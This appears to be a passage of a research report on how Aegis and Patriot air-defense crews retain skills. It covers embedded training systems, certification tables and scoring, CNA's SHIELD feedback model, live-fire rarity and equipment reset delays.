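Normally, a radar receives an echo, a computer turns it into a track, and the track appears on the operators' screens. Trainers can insert a false target at any of these stages. The Institute for Simulation and Training's *Study Plan for the Joint Working Group for Embedded Training (ET-JWG)* (1989) lists Navy examples of each. One device controlled the radio signals inside a ship's radars. Another, then in development, imitated the radar picture and the replies to identification signals. A third produced simulated threats inside the computer that controls a ship's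 missiles.

Aegis and Patriot create training targets in software. An Aegis ship's computers run a simulated mission, and the watch team works through it at its real workstations. Patriot's version runs on the computers in the battery's engagement control station and in the battalion's control center.

Where a simulated target enters the system affects what a crew can learn. A false radar echo goes through the same processing as a real one, so the crew sees any mistakes the processing makes. A track created entirely in software skips the radar, so a scenario writer would have to think of something like the interference behind the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown and add it.

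### The 1982 study and its unanswered question

Army researchers were writing about embedded training by 1980, but the idea gained high-level support from the Defense Science Board's *Training and Training Technology* (1982). The board advises the Pentagon, and its panel of retired commanders, industrialists and educators had spent that summer studying military training. The panel heard complaints that training devices often arrived months or years after the weapons they were for, and found that weapons programs tended to cut training first when money ran short.

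As one remedy, they recommended that new weapons include both embedded training and a way to measure and record performance, and that designers consider these early. They also wanted defense officials to determine the "potential and real value" of doing so.

Seven years later, many Navy systems had some embedded training, but researchers still knew little about how well it worked. A working group from the Army, Navy and Air Force planned to find out, but expected funding to be a major obstacle.

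### The Advanced Embedded Training System

By the late 1990s, Aegis crews could train at sea with the built-in Aegis Combat Training System. A typical scenario had up to 100 tracks. In an hour, most operators on the air-defense team would select hundreds of track symbols, make thousands of keystrokes and speak dozens of messages.

The system did not help trainers record any of this. Nearly every trainee needed a trainer, usually a more experienced member of the ship's own team, to watch and take notes. Some trainers concentrated on how operators worked the controls and others on tactics. Zachary, Bilazarian and colleagues, in *Advanced Embedded Training Concepts for Shipboard Systems*, add that crews often waited hours for a debriefing, or days or weeks if the exercise involved several ships.

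The Navy's Advanced Embedded Training System was meant to let one instructor handle four trainees. Zachary, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1999), in *The Advanced Embedded Training System (AETS)*, describe how it worked:

1. **Expert model.** For each position on the team, a program followed the simulated battle and worked out what an experienced operator would do. The program for the officer coordinating air defense contained 25 broad tasks and more than 500 smaller goals. Trainees often did something unexpected, or nothing, so it also had to work out the best way to recover.
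2. **Recording.** The system captured each trainee's keystrokes, speech and eye movements, and grouped them into 179 types of meaningful action, such as entering an aircraft's identity.
3. **Comparison.** It checked whether the trainee had taken each expected action within a set time.
4. **Diagnosis.** It traced each action back to the knowledge the action required, and updated an estimate of what the trainee knew.
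5. **Feedback.** The trainee got a brief message or a highlighted item on the screen. The instructor got fuller results on a handheld computer, to use in the debriefing.

The third step compared whole actions because many different key sequences could be correct. Two good operators might call up an aircraft's speed through different menus, but instructors generally agreed on what an operator should do about the aircraft. The feedback had to be brief because pausing the battle for one trainee would have stopped it for the whole team.

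The handheld computer could also save a conversation that had begun up to 30 seconds earlier, since instructors often realize only after hearing an exchange that it mattered.

### One track, second by second

Zachary and colleagues illustrate the process with track 1125, an unidentified F-4 fighter that appears two and a half minutes into a scenario, 50 nautical miles from the ship. At 500 knots, it could reach the ship in six minutes. The air-defense coordinator has 30 seconds to make the first responses.

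| Expected action | Expert model | Trainee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the track | 2:36 | 2:38 | Completed |
| View its movement and identity data | 2:37 | 2:40 | Completed |
| Change its identity from "pending" to "suspect" | 2:39 | Not done | Omitted |
| Select it again as a possible threat | 2:43 | 2:50 | Completed |
| View the updated data | 2:44 | 2:52 | Completed |

The system records the omission at 3:00, when the time runs out. Ten seconds later, a message on the trainee's screen prompts the trainee to change the track's identity. If the trainee does so, the rest of the team can carry on with the correct information.

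The omission also lowers the system's estimate of what the trainee knows. The developers were trying two methods of updating this estimate, one of which was Bayesian inference. For example, suppose the system starts with an 80 percent probability that the trainee knows when to mark a track as suspect. Suppose also that operators who know this still fail to do it 10 percent of the time because they are busy, while those who don't know it fail 90 percent of the time. One omission then lowers the probability to 31 percent, and a second lowers it to 5 percent. If the trainee gets the second track right instead, the probability returns to 80 percent.

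The recording can also narrow down the cause of a mistake. This trainee looked at the data for track 1125 twice, so they had noticed the track. They may not have known what the data implied, or another track may have distracted them before they entered the change. An operator who never looked at the track would have a different problem, and more practice at identifying aircraft might not solve it.

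However, the score for this track is a weak measure of judgment. A trainee who labeled every unknown aircraft as suspect out of habit would get full marks. The system also counts the trainee's second look as a check on a possible threat, although the trainee never labeled the track as one.

The system's expected actions came from doctrine, standard procedures and what experts usually do. This makes it a good check on whether operators remember the routine, but a weaker one on whether they can recognize when the routine is wrong. The prompts are also a concern, because an operator who waits for one is acting on a decision the computer has already made, like a pilot following the flight director.

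### What became of it

In August 1998, a team of four operators worked through scenarios on a prototype with simulated consoles at a Lockheed Martin laboratory. Navy instructors and operators were enthusiastic, but the developers wrote that it was "too early to assess the operational value of the system". They planned to connect the prototype to shipboard equipment next, and to install it at the Aegis training center in Dahlgren for further evaluation.

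No published study seems to have measured whether the system helped crews retain their skills. Enthusiasm in a laboratory is a reason to continue a project, but it doesn't show that an operator would perform better after six months without an engagement.

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Simulation is no longer just for the laboratory*, some of the technology survived in Virtual At-Sea Training, which lets ships and other forces practice firing at real or synthetic targets.

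In 2018 a Navy training center began SHIPMATE, another project to tailor Aegis training to each student. Its name is almost the same as that of the earlier handheld computer, ShipMATE, but it teaches maintenance to sailors from allied navies, not air defense to watch teams. *Precision Training in Surface Combatant Systems* (Spruill, Beaubien and Kleinman, 2020) reports that most of the US military's AI-based training was still in research or prototype form. The full 1990s system therefore probably never became standard equipment on ships.

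### What crews can use

Aegis has had embedded training since at least the 1980s, and one of the 2020 paper's co-authors was responsible at the time for developing more of it. The original version was meant to help both individual operators and whole teams learn new skills and maintain old ones.

Patriot's equivalent is the Troop Proficiency Trainer. *Training Devices and Aerial Targets*, a chapter of an Army air-defense handbook from 2000, describes it as software for practicing detection, identification and engagement while an enemy jams the radar. It is for the officers and assistants who fight the air battle in the battery and at the battalion's control center. The Army's school could run the same software on a simulator with eight replica consoles. Patriot has changed a great deal since 2000, so these details may be out of date.

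The trainer can serve one battery or link several to their battalion. Linked sessions are valuable because some dangerous mistakes, such as the one the tactical director made in the F/A-18 shootdown, involve more than one control station. If the simulation reproduced the launchers' behavior, a linked session could let a director make that mistake without harming anyone.

It is less clear what embedded training soldiers will have on the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS). This new Army command system is meant to let any connected sensor support the best available weapon. The U.S. Army's *Center supports battle command system from lab to field* (2025) reports that soldiers from units in Europe and Korea visited an Army laboratory in Alabama to become familiar with it. The visit doesn't show whether the system can also train soldiers at their own consoles, because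 they would have needed an introduction either way.

The Army as a whole wants more embedded training. In April 2026 Amit Kapadia, an Army simulation engineer, said commanders wanted training built into aircraft and ground vehicles instead of kept in "separate boxes". The Army was creating the post of chief engineer for embedded training, but Kapadia said his office was still asking "how do we do that?" (Magnuson, 2026, *Army Moving Toward ‘Embedded Training’ to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises*).

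### The case for training in place

Embedded training helps crews retain skills mainly by giving them easier access to practice. A crew that has to travel to a simulator may practice only a few times a year, but one that trains at its own consoles could do so every week, and short, spaced sessions help people retain skills. A ship's crew can also practice for a particular region on the way there.

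Crews also train on the equipment and software they will fight with, so the controls and displays are realistic. Zachary and colleagues argue that realism "ceases to be an issue" in such training, but the simulated battle can still be unrealistic, for instance if every track is labeled correctly.

Crews without recent combat have the most to gain from embedded training, since it may be their only regular chance to order a shot. Crews who have fought recently need less practice at that and could instead train for what their battles did not require, such as overruling a wrong label or working with aircraft they rarely see.

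### Training and standing watch

A console running a simulated battle may not be available for a real one. Patriot's trainer runs off-line, so a battery has to stop guarding its sector to use it. On some Navy ships, a program that taught operators to use their consoles occupied anywhere from 20 percent to nearly all of the consoles. Aegis training could run either on-line or off-line, which suggests an Aegis ship had more choice.

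Embedded training need not take much time. If each of a battery's three crews trained for half an hour twice a week, the battery would be unavailable for three hours, or about 2 percent of the week. Switching back to live operation would take additional time, which commanders should measure rather than assume is negligible.

Even 2 percent may be too much if a ballistic missile could arrive at any time. Commanders can reduce the risk by having a neighboring battery cover the sector, and a ship can train before it comes within range of an enemy. But these solutions work best for units that are not alone or in immediate danger. A single battery that is on constant alert but has nothing to shoot at for months may badly need the practice and have no safe time for it. Patriot's tabletop simulator is a better choice for such a battery because it leaves the real consoles free.

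Embedded training also depends on working equipment and wears it out faster. The 1989 plan warned of higher operating costs and more frequent equipment replacement. Maintenance delays have already cut into Patriot training, according to Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training*.

### Keeping simulated and real tracks apart

Some equipment can show simulated and real targets together. The 1989 plan describes a sonar trainer that did this. In air defense, the same approach would let a crew train while still monitoring the real airspace, and be tested without warning late in an ordinary shift.

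Confusing simulated targets with real ones during embedded training would be dangerous. A crew that mistook a simulated missile for a real one might fire an interceptor that could endanger real aircraft nearby. The opposite mistake could be worse, because operators might shoot down a real airliner they thought was part of the exercise, or fail to intercept a real missile they thought was simulated.

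Training off-line largely prevents crews from confusing simulated tracks with real ones, because the real tracks are not on the screen. If an exercise mixes the two, someone outside it should control a physical barrier to firing, such as the key on an Aegis ship. Patriot launchers could stay on standby, but the F/A-18 shootdown is a reason not to rely on that alone.

The display could also mark simulated tracks clearly. This would make mistakes less likely, but operators would know which tracks were tests, so the exercise could no longer test whether a tired crew notices a threat. The display could instead show the marks only to the supervisor, who would then have to stop the exercise as soon as a real track needed attention.

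A safer test would simulate an entire quiet shift off-line and introduce one mislabeled track in the tenth hour. The crew would know it was an exercise but not when anything would happen. The test would occupy the consoles for a whole shift, so it would suit a unit at its home base better than one on alert.

### Too few instructors and too few battles

A ship at sea has few people who can train others, and they are often the people who most need to stay in practice. An experienced officer who spends every session taking notes behind a trainee gets no practice ordering simulated shots. The Advanced Embedded Training System would have eased this problem by letting one instructor cover four trainees. Crews without such a system could take turns as trainer and trainee, though some sessions would then lack an expert trainer.

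New scenarios are also hard to produce. Zachary and colleagues explain that trainers usually start with a decision they want operators to face, but the software requires them to specify outside events, such as each aircraft's movements. Busy trainers are likely to reuse what they have. A crew training twice a week would need about 35 scenarios a year to stay within Hawley and colleagues' limit of about three uses per scenario.

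The Navy's researchers were developing a second program that would record how each operator and team had performed, then help the trainer choose or modify a scenario to work on their weaknesses. A trainer could also reuse a familiar scenario but change which aircraft were hostile, so that crews could not rely on memorized answers.

If those performance records went back to the end of each operator's training, they could also help researchers distinguish skills that operators had lost from skills they had never learned. The Defense Science Board's 1982 proposal to record performance as well as provide practice could have produced much of the missing evidence on skill decay in air-defense crews.

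## Certification, exercises and live firing

Army and Navy crews must be certified before they deploy, so they already take regular tests. How much their scores could help fill the gap in evidence on skill decay depends on whether the tests measure proficiency or only currency (whether crews have completed the required training recently).

### Currency and proficiency

A Patriot crew's certification status may not reflect its proficiency. A crew that passed last week may not be proficient if it did so by replaying a battle it had memorized, and one that has just spent four months shooting down missiles may be very proficient even though its next certification is overdue.

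*Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs, 2008), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis comparing Aegis with Patriot, cites the rules of US Strategic Command, which then coordinated missile defense worldwide. Under those rules, people qualify by demonstrating proficiency to a set standard, and certification is the final event that approves a crew for real missions. But senior commanders mostly see a short readiness rating, not the scores behind it. Biggs points out that two units can be equally certified even if one has an equipment maintainer with four years' experience and the other has a newcomer.

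Some readiness systems measure only whether training is up to date. *Performance Assessment Using Individual Skills Linked to Mission Outcomes* (Gilroy and Harris, 2020) describes one for naval aviators that counts training events and the resources they use but doesn't measure how well anyone performs. Gilroy and Harris's team scored individual aviators' actions in hundreds of F/A-18 training events. Aviators with far more flight hours did worse on almost every measure than less experienced colleagues who had recently had focused, realistic training.

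If the same is true of missile crews, long experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice, and logged hours are a poor measure of skill. However, Gilroy and Harris give no figures for this comparison, and they work for the company that developed the scoring software.

### Patriot's twelve gunnery tables

Patriot soldiers train and certify through twelve "gunnery tables", which are groups of tasks that get harder as the numbers rise. Biggs describes the system as it stood in 2008:

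| Level | Tables | Focus | Difficulty of the simulated battles (1 to 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | I–IV | Each soldier's own job | 1–5 |
| Intermediate | V–VIII | Working as a crew and as a battery | 6–11 |
| Advanced | IX–XII | Harder battles, with the final test at night | 11–17 |

Table VIII is the minimum for deployment. The battery has to pack up, drive to a new site, set up its equipment, start the system and fight a simulated air battle. The battles at this level last 45 to 60 minutes and include hostile aircraft, ballistic missiles and equipment failures.

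Preparing for certification takes a lot of time. Soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, spent several weeks living as if they were deployed before they completed Table VIII in May 2015, according to the military news service DVIDS (2015). One battery was trying to certify as a whole for the first time since it returned from a deployment in 2014.

Table XII requires crews to cope with more change. *Train as you Fight* (Neff, 2017) describes a battery in the Pacific that faced simulated chemical attacks, new threats and repeated changes of orders during a four-week exercise. The Army called it the first battery in the region to complete the advanced certification as a unit. Biggs lists Table XII as a yearly requirement for crews, so perhaps the rules had changed by 2017, or few batteries were going beyond the minimum.

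### What the evaluator scores

Biggs reproduces a sample score sheet for the air battle. A crew starts with 200 points and needs 140 to pass. It loses 3 points for each step it does wrong and 6 for each step it skips. It loses 30 points for each hostile aircraft or missile that reaches a defended site because of a crew error, and 61 for each friendly aircraft it engages by its own error.

One wrong shot at a friendly aircraft therefore leaves at most 139 points, so the crew fails. A crew that lets two attackers through but makes no other mistakes has exactly 140 points and passes. Table VIII tests more than switch operation, because the sheet also covers fighting after communications fail and evaluators can ask questions to check that operators understand what they are doing.

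The friendly-fire penalty, however, matters only if the scenario includes a friendly aircraft that the crew might plausibly shoot at. It also depends on what the evaluator counts as a crew error. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, American investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed its procedures. An evaluator who reasoned the same way might deduct nothing from a crew that trusted a wrong label.

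### How long a certificate lasts

Under the 2008 rules, a crew had to pass Table VIII within 180 days of joining the unit and every 180 days after that, until it passed the advanced level. It then had to pass Table XII once a year. A battery lost its certification if one of its equipment crews failed an evaluation or if it had too few certified crews, such as fewer than two for the engagement control station.

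Savannah, in *Deployed PATRIOT reload crew certifiably ready*, reports that the five-person crews who reload Patriot launchers must certify 90 days after a new member joins and every 180 days after that. One crew with two newcomers loaded four missile canisters in 53 minutes, within the one-hour limit. If each member stays for three years, a newcomer arrives about every seven months, so turnover requires a new test almost as often as the 180-day schedule does. Retesting after a newcomer joins seems sensible, since a newcomer can disrupt a crew's coordination.

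The 180-day interval between Table VIII tests is long compared with measured decay rates. At the average rate in the 2025 meta-analysis, people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months without practice. A crew that didn't practice between tests would lose nearly half its gain by the next one, and a crew that went a year without practice before Table XII would lose most of it. Crews do practice between tests, so their real losses should be smaller. The average also comes from motor tasks rather than from judging tracks.

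Announcing the test in advance is a bigger problem than the interval between tests. Crews train hard for weeks beforehand and can relearn what they have forgotten, so their scores show them at their best. A commander can't tell from those scores how they would have performed in the fifth month after the previous test. To find out, the Army could keep the announced test for certification and also give some crews an unannounced simulated air battle on a random date.

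The Army would also have to keep the results. Biggs found that Patriot evaluators recorded scores by hand and that the Army had no shared database for them. Scores from the same operators every six months, with the dates of any practice in between, would be the closest thing yet to a long-term study of skill decay in Patriot crews.

### Rehearsed drills and one battalion's program

The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns thought Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares explain that this standard was Table VIII. Soldiers were supposed to leave the Army's school with the skills of the earlier Table IV, but trainers in the units generally told Hawley and Mares that new soldiers fell short of that level.

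Hawley and Mares object to rote drills for the air battle but not for moving and setting up a battery. A score sheet with points for each step encourages such drills, since crews can raise their scores by rehearsing the list. This is much less of a problem if the evaluator chooses a battle the crew has never seen.

As a model for better training, they describe the program of one Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment. The battalion used the same twelve gunnery tables but gave soldiers 90 days after arrival to finish the basic level, 180 for the intermediate and 270 for the advanced. It tracked each soldier's and crew's progress on standard forms. Crews that passed Table XII went on to reading, tactical seminars and refresher training for the rest of their time in the unit, because the battalion considered air battle skills "highly perishable".

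Hawley and Mares liked this structure but thought the pace was too fast. Even at 40 hours a week, 270 days provides only about 1,500 hours of practice, less than a third of the 5,000 they considered necessary for entry-level expertise. They wanted training with unfamiliar scenarios and expert feedback to continue undiminished after Table XII, and they wanted someone to check that evaluators applied the standards honestly.

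One suggestion for reducing the effects of turnover is to teach crews how to coordinate. In Army aviation research cited in support, this worked as well as keeping the same aircrews together. Patriot crews who learned a common way to share and check work might therefore lose less when a member left.

The battalion's program is sensibly designed, but Hawley and Mares report no scores comparing its crews with other battalions'. It also needs enough experts to run it. The Army has tried to produce more of them with a six-week course for officers, which Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* traces to problems during the Iraq war. Students must score at least 90 percent on every written exam, with one retest allowed, and graduates are supposed to train others in their units. But the course mainly teaches officers to understand the system and plan a defense, and Fort Sill states that it is not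 a course in air battle management.

### From a single ship to a strike group

Biggs describes the unit-level phase, the first stage of a Navy ship's preparation for deployment, as it was in 2008. Outside assessors watched the ship's own trainers run increasingly difficult scenarios, because the Navy wanted each crew to be able to keep training itself at sea. For ballistic missile defense, the ship also needed working equipment, fully qualified watch teams, and graduates of at least 80 percent of the required courses. A typical destroyer had to certify in twenty areas, so its crew had to split their time among air defense, hunting submarines, gunnery and other areas.

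The Navy kept much better records than the Army. Its database held results for individual training events, so commanders could see when a ship was getting worse at one task even if its overall rating hadn't changed. Ships also had to do a missile-defense exercise every quarter, twice as often as Patriot crews had to repeat Table VIII.

The next stage is Surface Warfare Advanced Tactical Training (SWATT), in which crews from several ships train together for three weeks or more, in port and at sea. They practice defending against missiles and aircraft and fighting submarines and other ships. The last stage adds the rest of the strike group, including the carrier and its aircraft. This is a crew's best chance to practice telling returning friendly jets from incoming missiles before combat. USS Gettysburg's group had only two of the ten days planned for this.

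Urgent missions can also cut the sequence short. Biggs notes that a ship could deploy once it had its unit-level certificate, and suggests that the first destroyers the Navy sent out for ballistic missile defense, in 2004 and 2005, did so. Such a ship would be current under the rules, but its crew might have had little practice with the forces around it.

Linked simulators let units that are far apart take part in the same exercise. In *Integrating and Presenting Performance Information in Simulation-Based Air Warfare Scenarios*, Radtke, Johnston and colleagues (2007) mention a March 2006 exercise that took 72 hours and would have taken more than two weeks three years earlier. Because exercises take less time, instructors have more of them to judge. Radtke and colleagues tested a system for recording aircrew performance that captured 11 of the 28 measures automatically, and instructors had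 to enter the other 17 by hand.

### How SHIELD scores a watch team

For a long time, instructors at SWATT judged missile defense by experience and intuition. An analyst at CNA, a nonprofit research organization that works for the Navy, thought crews also needed numbers. So CNA built a computer model called SHIELD (Simulating High-Speed Innumerable Efficient Layered Defenses).

After each simulated attack, the Navy sends CNA a record of what the ships fired, at what, from where and when. The SHIELD model estimates how many of the incoming missiles would have got through, which analysts call "leakers". The attack is rated green if the estimate is no leakers, orange if it is one and red if it is more than one.

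A simplified example shows why estimating the chance of stopping every missile is better than counting shots. Suppose four missiles approach a ship, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. If the watch team fires one interceptor at each missile, the chance of stopping all four is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent. If it fires two at each, the chance of missing any one missile falls to 4 percent, and the chance of stopping all four rises to about 85 percent, but the team has four fewer interceptors for the next attack. If it fires the same eight interceptors at only three of the missiles and overlooks the fourth, its interceptors cannot stop all four.

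CNA delivers its analysis within 12 hours, while the watch team still remembers its thinking. The analysis estimates what would have happened if the team had chosen different missiles or tactics. Danny Powell, the analyst who started the project, says the purpose is to improve the discussion, not to grade crews. CNA has been working to hand the model over to the Navy and to make it produce results during the exercise.

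SHIELD measures proficiency because its result depends on what the team did, not on when it last trained. As CNA describes it, the score is based on missiles that get through, not on friendly aircraft the team shoots at by mistake, so a team that fired at everything could get an excellent score. The score also covers the whole team and doesn't identify who missed a track or why. Instructors would also need a count of wrong engagements and recordings of each operator's actions.

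Fast, specific feedback probably helps crews learn, but CNA has not reported whether crews who receive it perform better months later. The Navy could test whether the benefit lasts by giving the same crews another simulated attack halfway through their deployment.

### Scripted exercises and the Red Sea

Feedback is of limited use if the crew knows in advance what will happen. In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, Filipoff argues that the Navy's scripted training hid a decline in technical competence. This criticism dates from about 2018, so it concerns crews who trained before the fighting that began in late 2023.

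Much of Filipoff's evidence comes from October 2016, when American warships came under missile fire in the Red Sea. The Navy's center for surface-warfare tactics concluded afterward that the local environment had affected the ships' combat systems in ways the center had not seen before in a live engagement. Until then, its best information had come from computer simulations and live firing off Virginia and Southern California, where conditions are less challenging.

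Temperature, humidity and wind can bend or absorb radar signals. In 20 live-fire exercises, the distance at which an Aegis radar began to track a target varied by a factor of three to four. Against a missile flying at 300 meters per second, a crew has 100 seconds if the radar picks it up at 30 kilometers, but only 33 seconds if the radar picks it up at 10 kilometers. A crew that had always trained in the same waters could judge accurately how much time it would have there and be badly wrong elsewhere. More frequent practice in the same waters would not correct this, because the crew never learned to judge the time it would have in other conditions.

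This is a good argument for more varied exercises, but it doesn't prove that scripts caused the problem. The Navy had also not widely installed instruments for measuring these conditions on its ships, although it had tested them successfully by 2001. Crews without them would have been at a disadvantage however unpredictable their training was.

After the 2016 attacks, the Navy quickly updated SWATT and its live-fire exercises, brought back an advanced course for radar operators and turned the attacks into a case study for its schools. Specialists visited every ship that was deployed or about to deploy to make sure it had the latest tactics and settings. The crews who fought well in the Red Sea from October 2023 trained after these changes, but it isn't possible to tell how much the changes helped them.

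### What live firing adds, and why it is rare

In a live firing, the crew launches a real missile, and the radar must track a real target in that day's weather. The crew learns whether its equipment and settings work together, which a simulator can only imitate. Operators who have already experienced a launch may also be less startled by their first one in combat.

Live firing is a poorer test of identification. Other aircraft have to stay out of the area for safety, so the crew knows that the approaching track is the target. The crew can destroy that target without showing that it could tell a missile from a friendly jet.

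Live firing is also expensive. A modern interceptor costs millions of dollars, and each one a crew fires in training is one fewer for combat. Realistic targets are scarce as well. Filipoff reports that the Navy launched several hundred target missiles a year, but almost all of them flew slower than sound. In the ten years after it introduced a new supersonic target in 2005, it launched fewer than 50 that could fly fast and low over the sea, as some modern anti-ship missiles do.

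That is fewer than five a year for a fleet that had more than seventy Aegis ships by 2008. Even if those targets had been spread evenly across the fleet, each ship would have faced one about every 14 years. Filipoff cites an admiral who said that the unit that shot down a supersonic target in 2016 was the first East Coast unit to do so in nearly 13 years. Many sailors could have joined and left the Navy in that time.

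Some crews have since gained far more firing experience in combat. USS Carney had 51 engagements in six months, more than the total number of supersonic sea-skimming targets the Navy launched in that decade, although many of Carney's targets were slower drones. For crews who have not fought, live firing is still too rare to maintain their skills. It is more useful for checking equipment and finding simulator errors, so that every crew can practice on better simulators.

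### Training time lost to repairs and deployments

Patriot crews can also lose the equipment they need for exercises. After a deployment to the Middle East, a battalion sends its equipment away for repairs, which the Army calls reset. Army policy was to return everything within 180 days, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Military Readiness* (2018) that only one of the seven battalions that went through reset in fiscal years 2014 to 2017 got all its equipment back in time. Two of the other six had planned delays because the Army was installing upgrades.

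The Army expected a battalion to be ready to deploy again on the 181st day after it came home, so late equipment left less time for training. Officers from two battalions told GAO they had to compress their field exercises. One commander called the shortened training "sufficient, but not optimal".

Battalions on the same base sometimes lent each other equipment, but two could not borrow any because their neighbors were deployed. Crews used simulators in the meantime. Brigade officials called the simulators a stopgap because soldiers could practice individual skills on them but could not train as a unit.

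Even when reset finishes on schedule, a crew can be without its own consoles for months, and it cannot do embedded training without them. Only units returning from the Middle East went through reset, so the crews most likely to lose their equipment today are those with recent combat experience. Their skills are fresher at the start but could fade before they can practice again as a unit.

GAO measured lost training time but did not measure whether crews' skills had declined. Battalion commanders told it that their units were still sufficiently trained to deploy, though commanders have an obvious incentive to say so. After the report, the Army traced 969 pieces of equipment from eight battalions and found that slow transport and unexpected repairs were among the main causes of late returns. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, which means the Army had analyzed the problem and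 begun to act on it but does not show that equipment now comes back on time. Long deployments since then have probably left even less time for training.

### Exercises compared with simulators and embedded training

The frequencies and costs in this table are rough judgments for a unit that has the equipment and people it needs.

| Method | Skills it covers best | Possible frequency | Cost per session | Quality of evidence |
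|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Identifying tracks, deciding, firing steps | Weekly or monthly | Low, once the simulator exists | Small experiments, mostly on other tasks |
| Embedded training | The same skills, on the crew's own consoles | Weekly, if the consoles are free | Low, plus wear on equipment | Favorable opinions of a prototype, but no retention study |
| Exercise on linked simulators | Coordination between distant units | A few times a year | Moderate | Good on time saved, weak on lasting skill |
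| Field or at-sea exercise | Teamwork, moving and setting up, working with real aircraft | Once or twice a year | High | Some detailed scores, but no comparison groups |
| Live firing | Launching missiles and checking equipment | Often years apart | Very high | Good on equipment, weak on crew skill |

Field and at-sea exercises are too infrequent to prevent skill decay on their own. Their main advantage is that they can reveal problems no single crew could find at its own consoles, such as a carrier's jets returning by a route the cruiser's watch team doesn't expect. Trainers can then turn these problems into simulator scenarios that crews practice every month.
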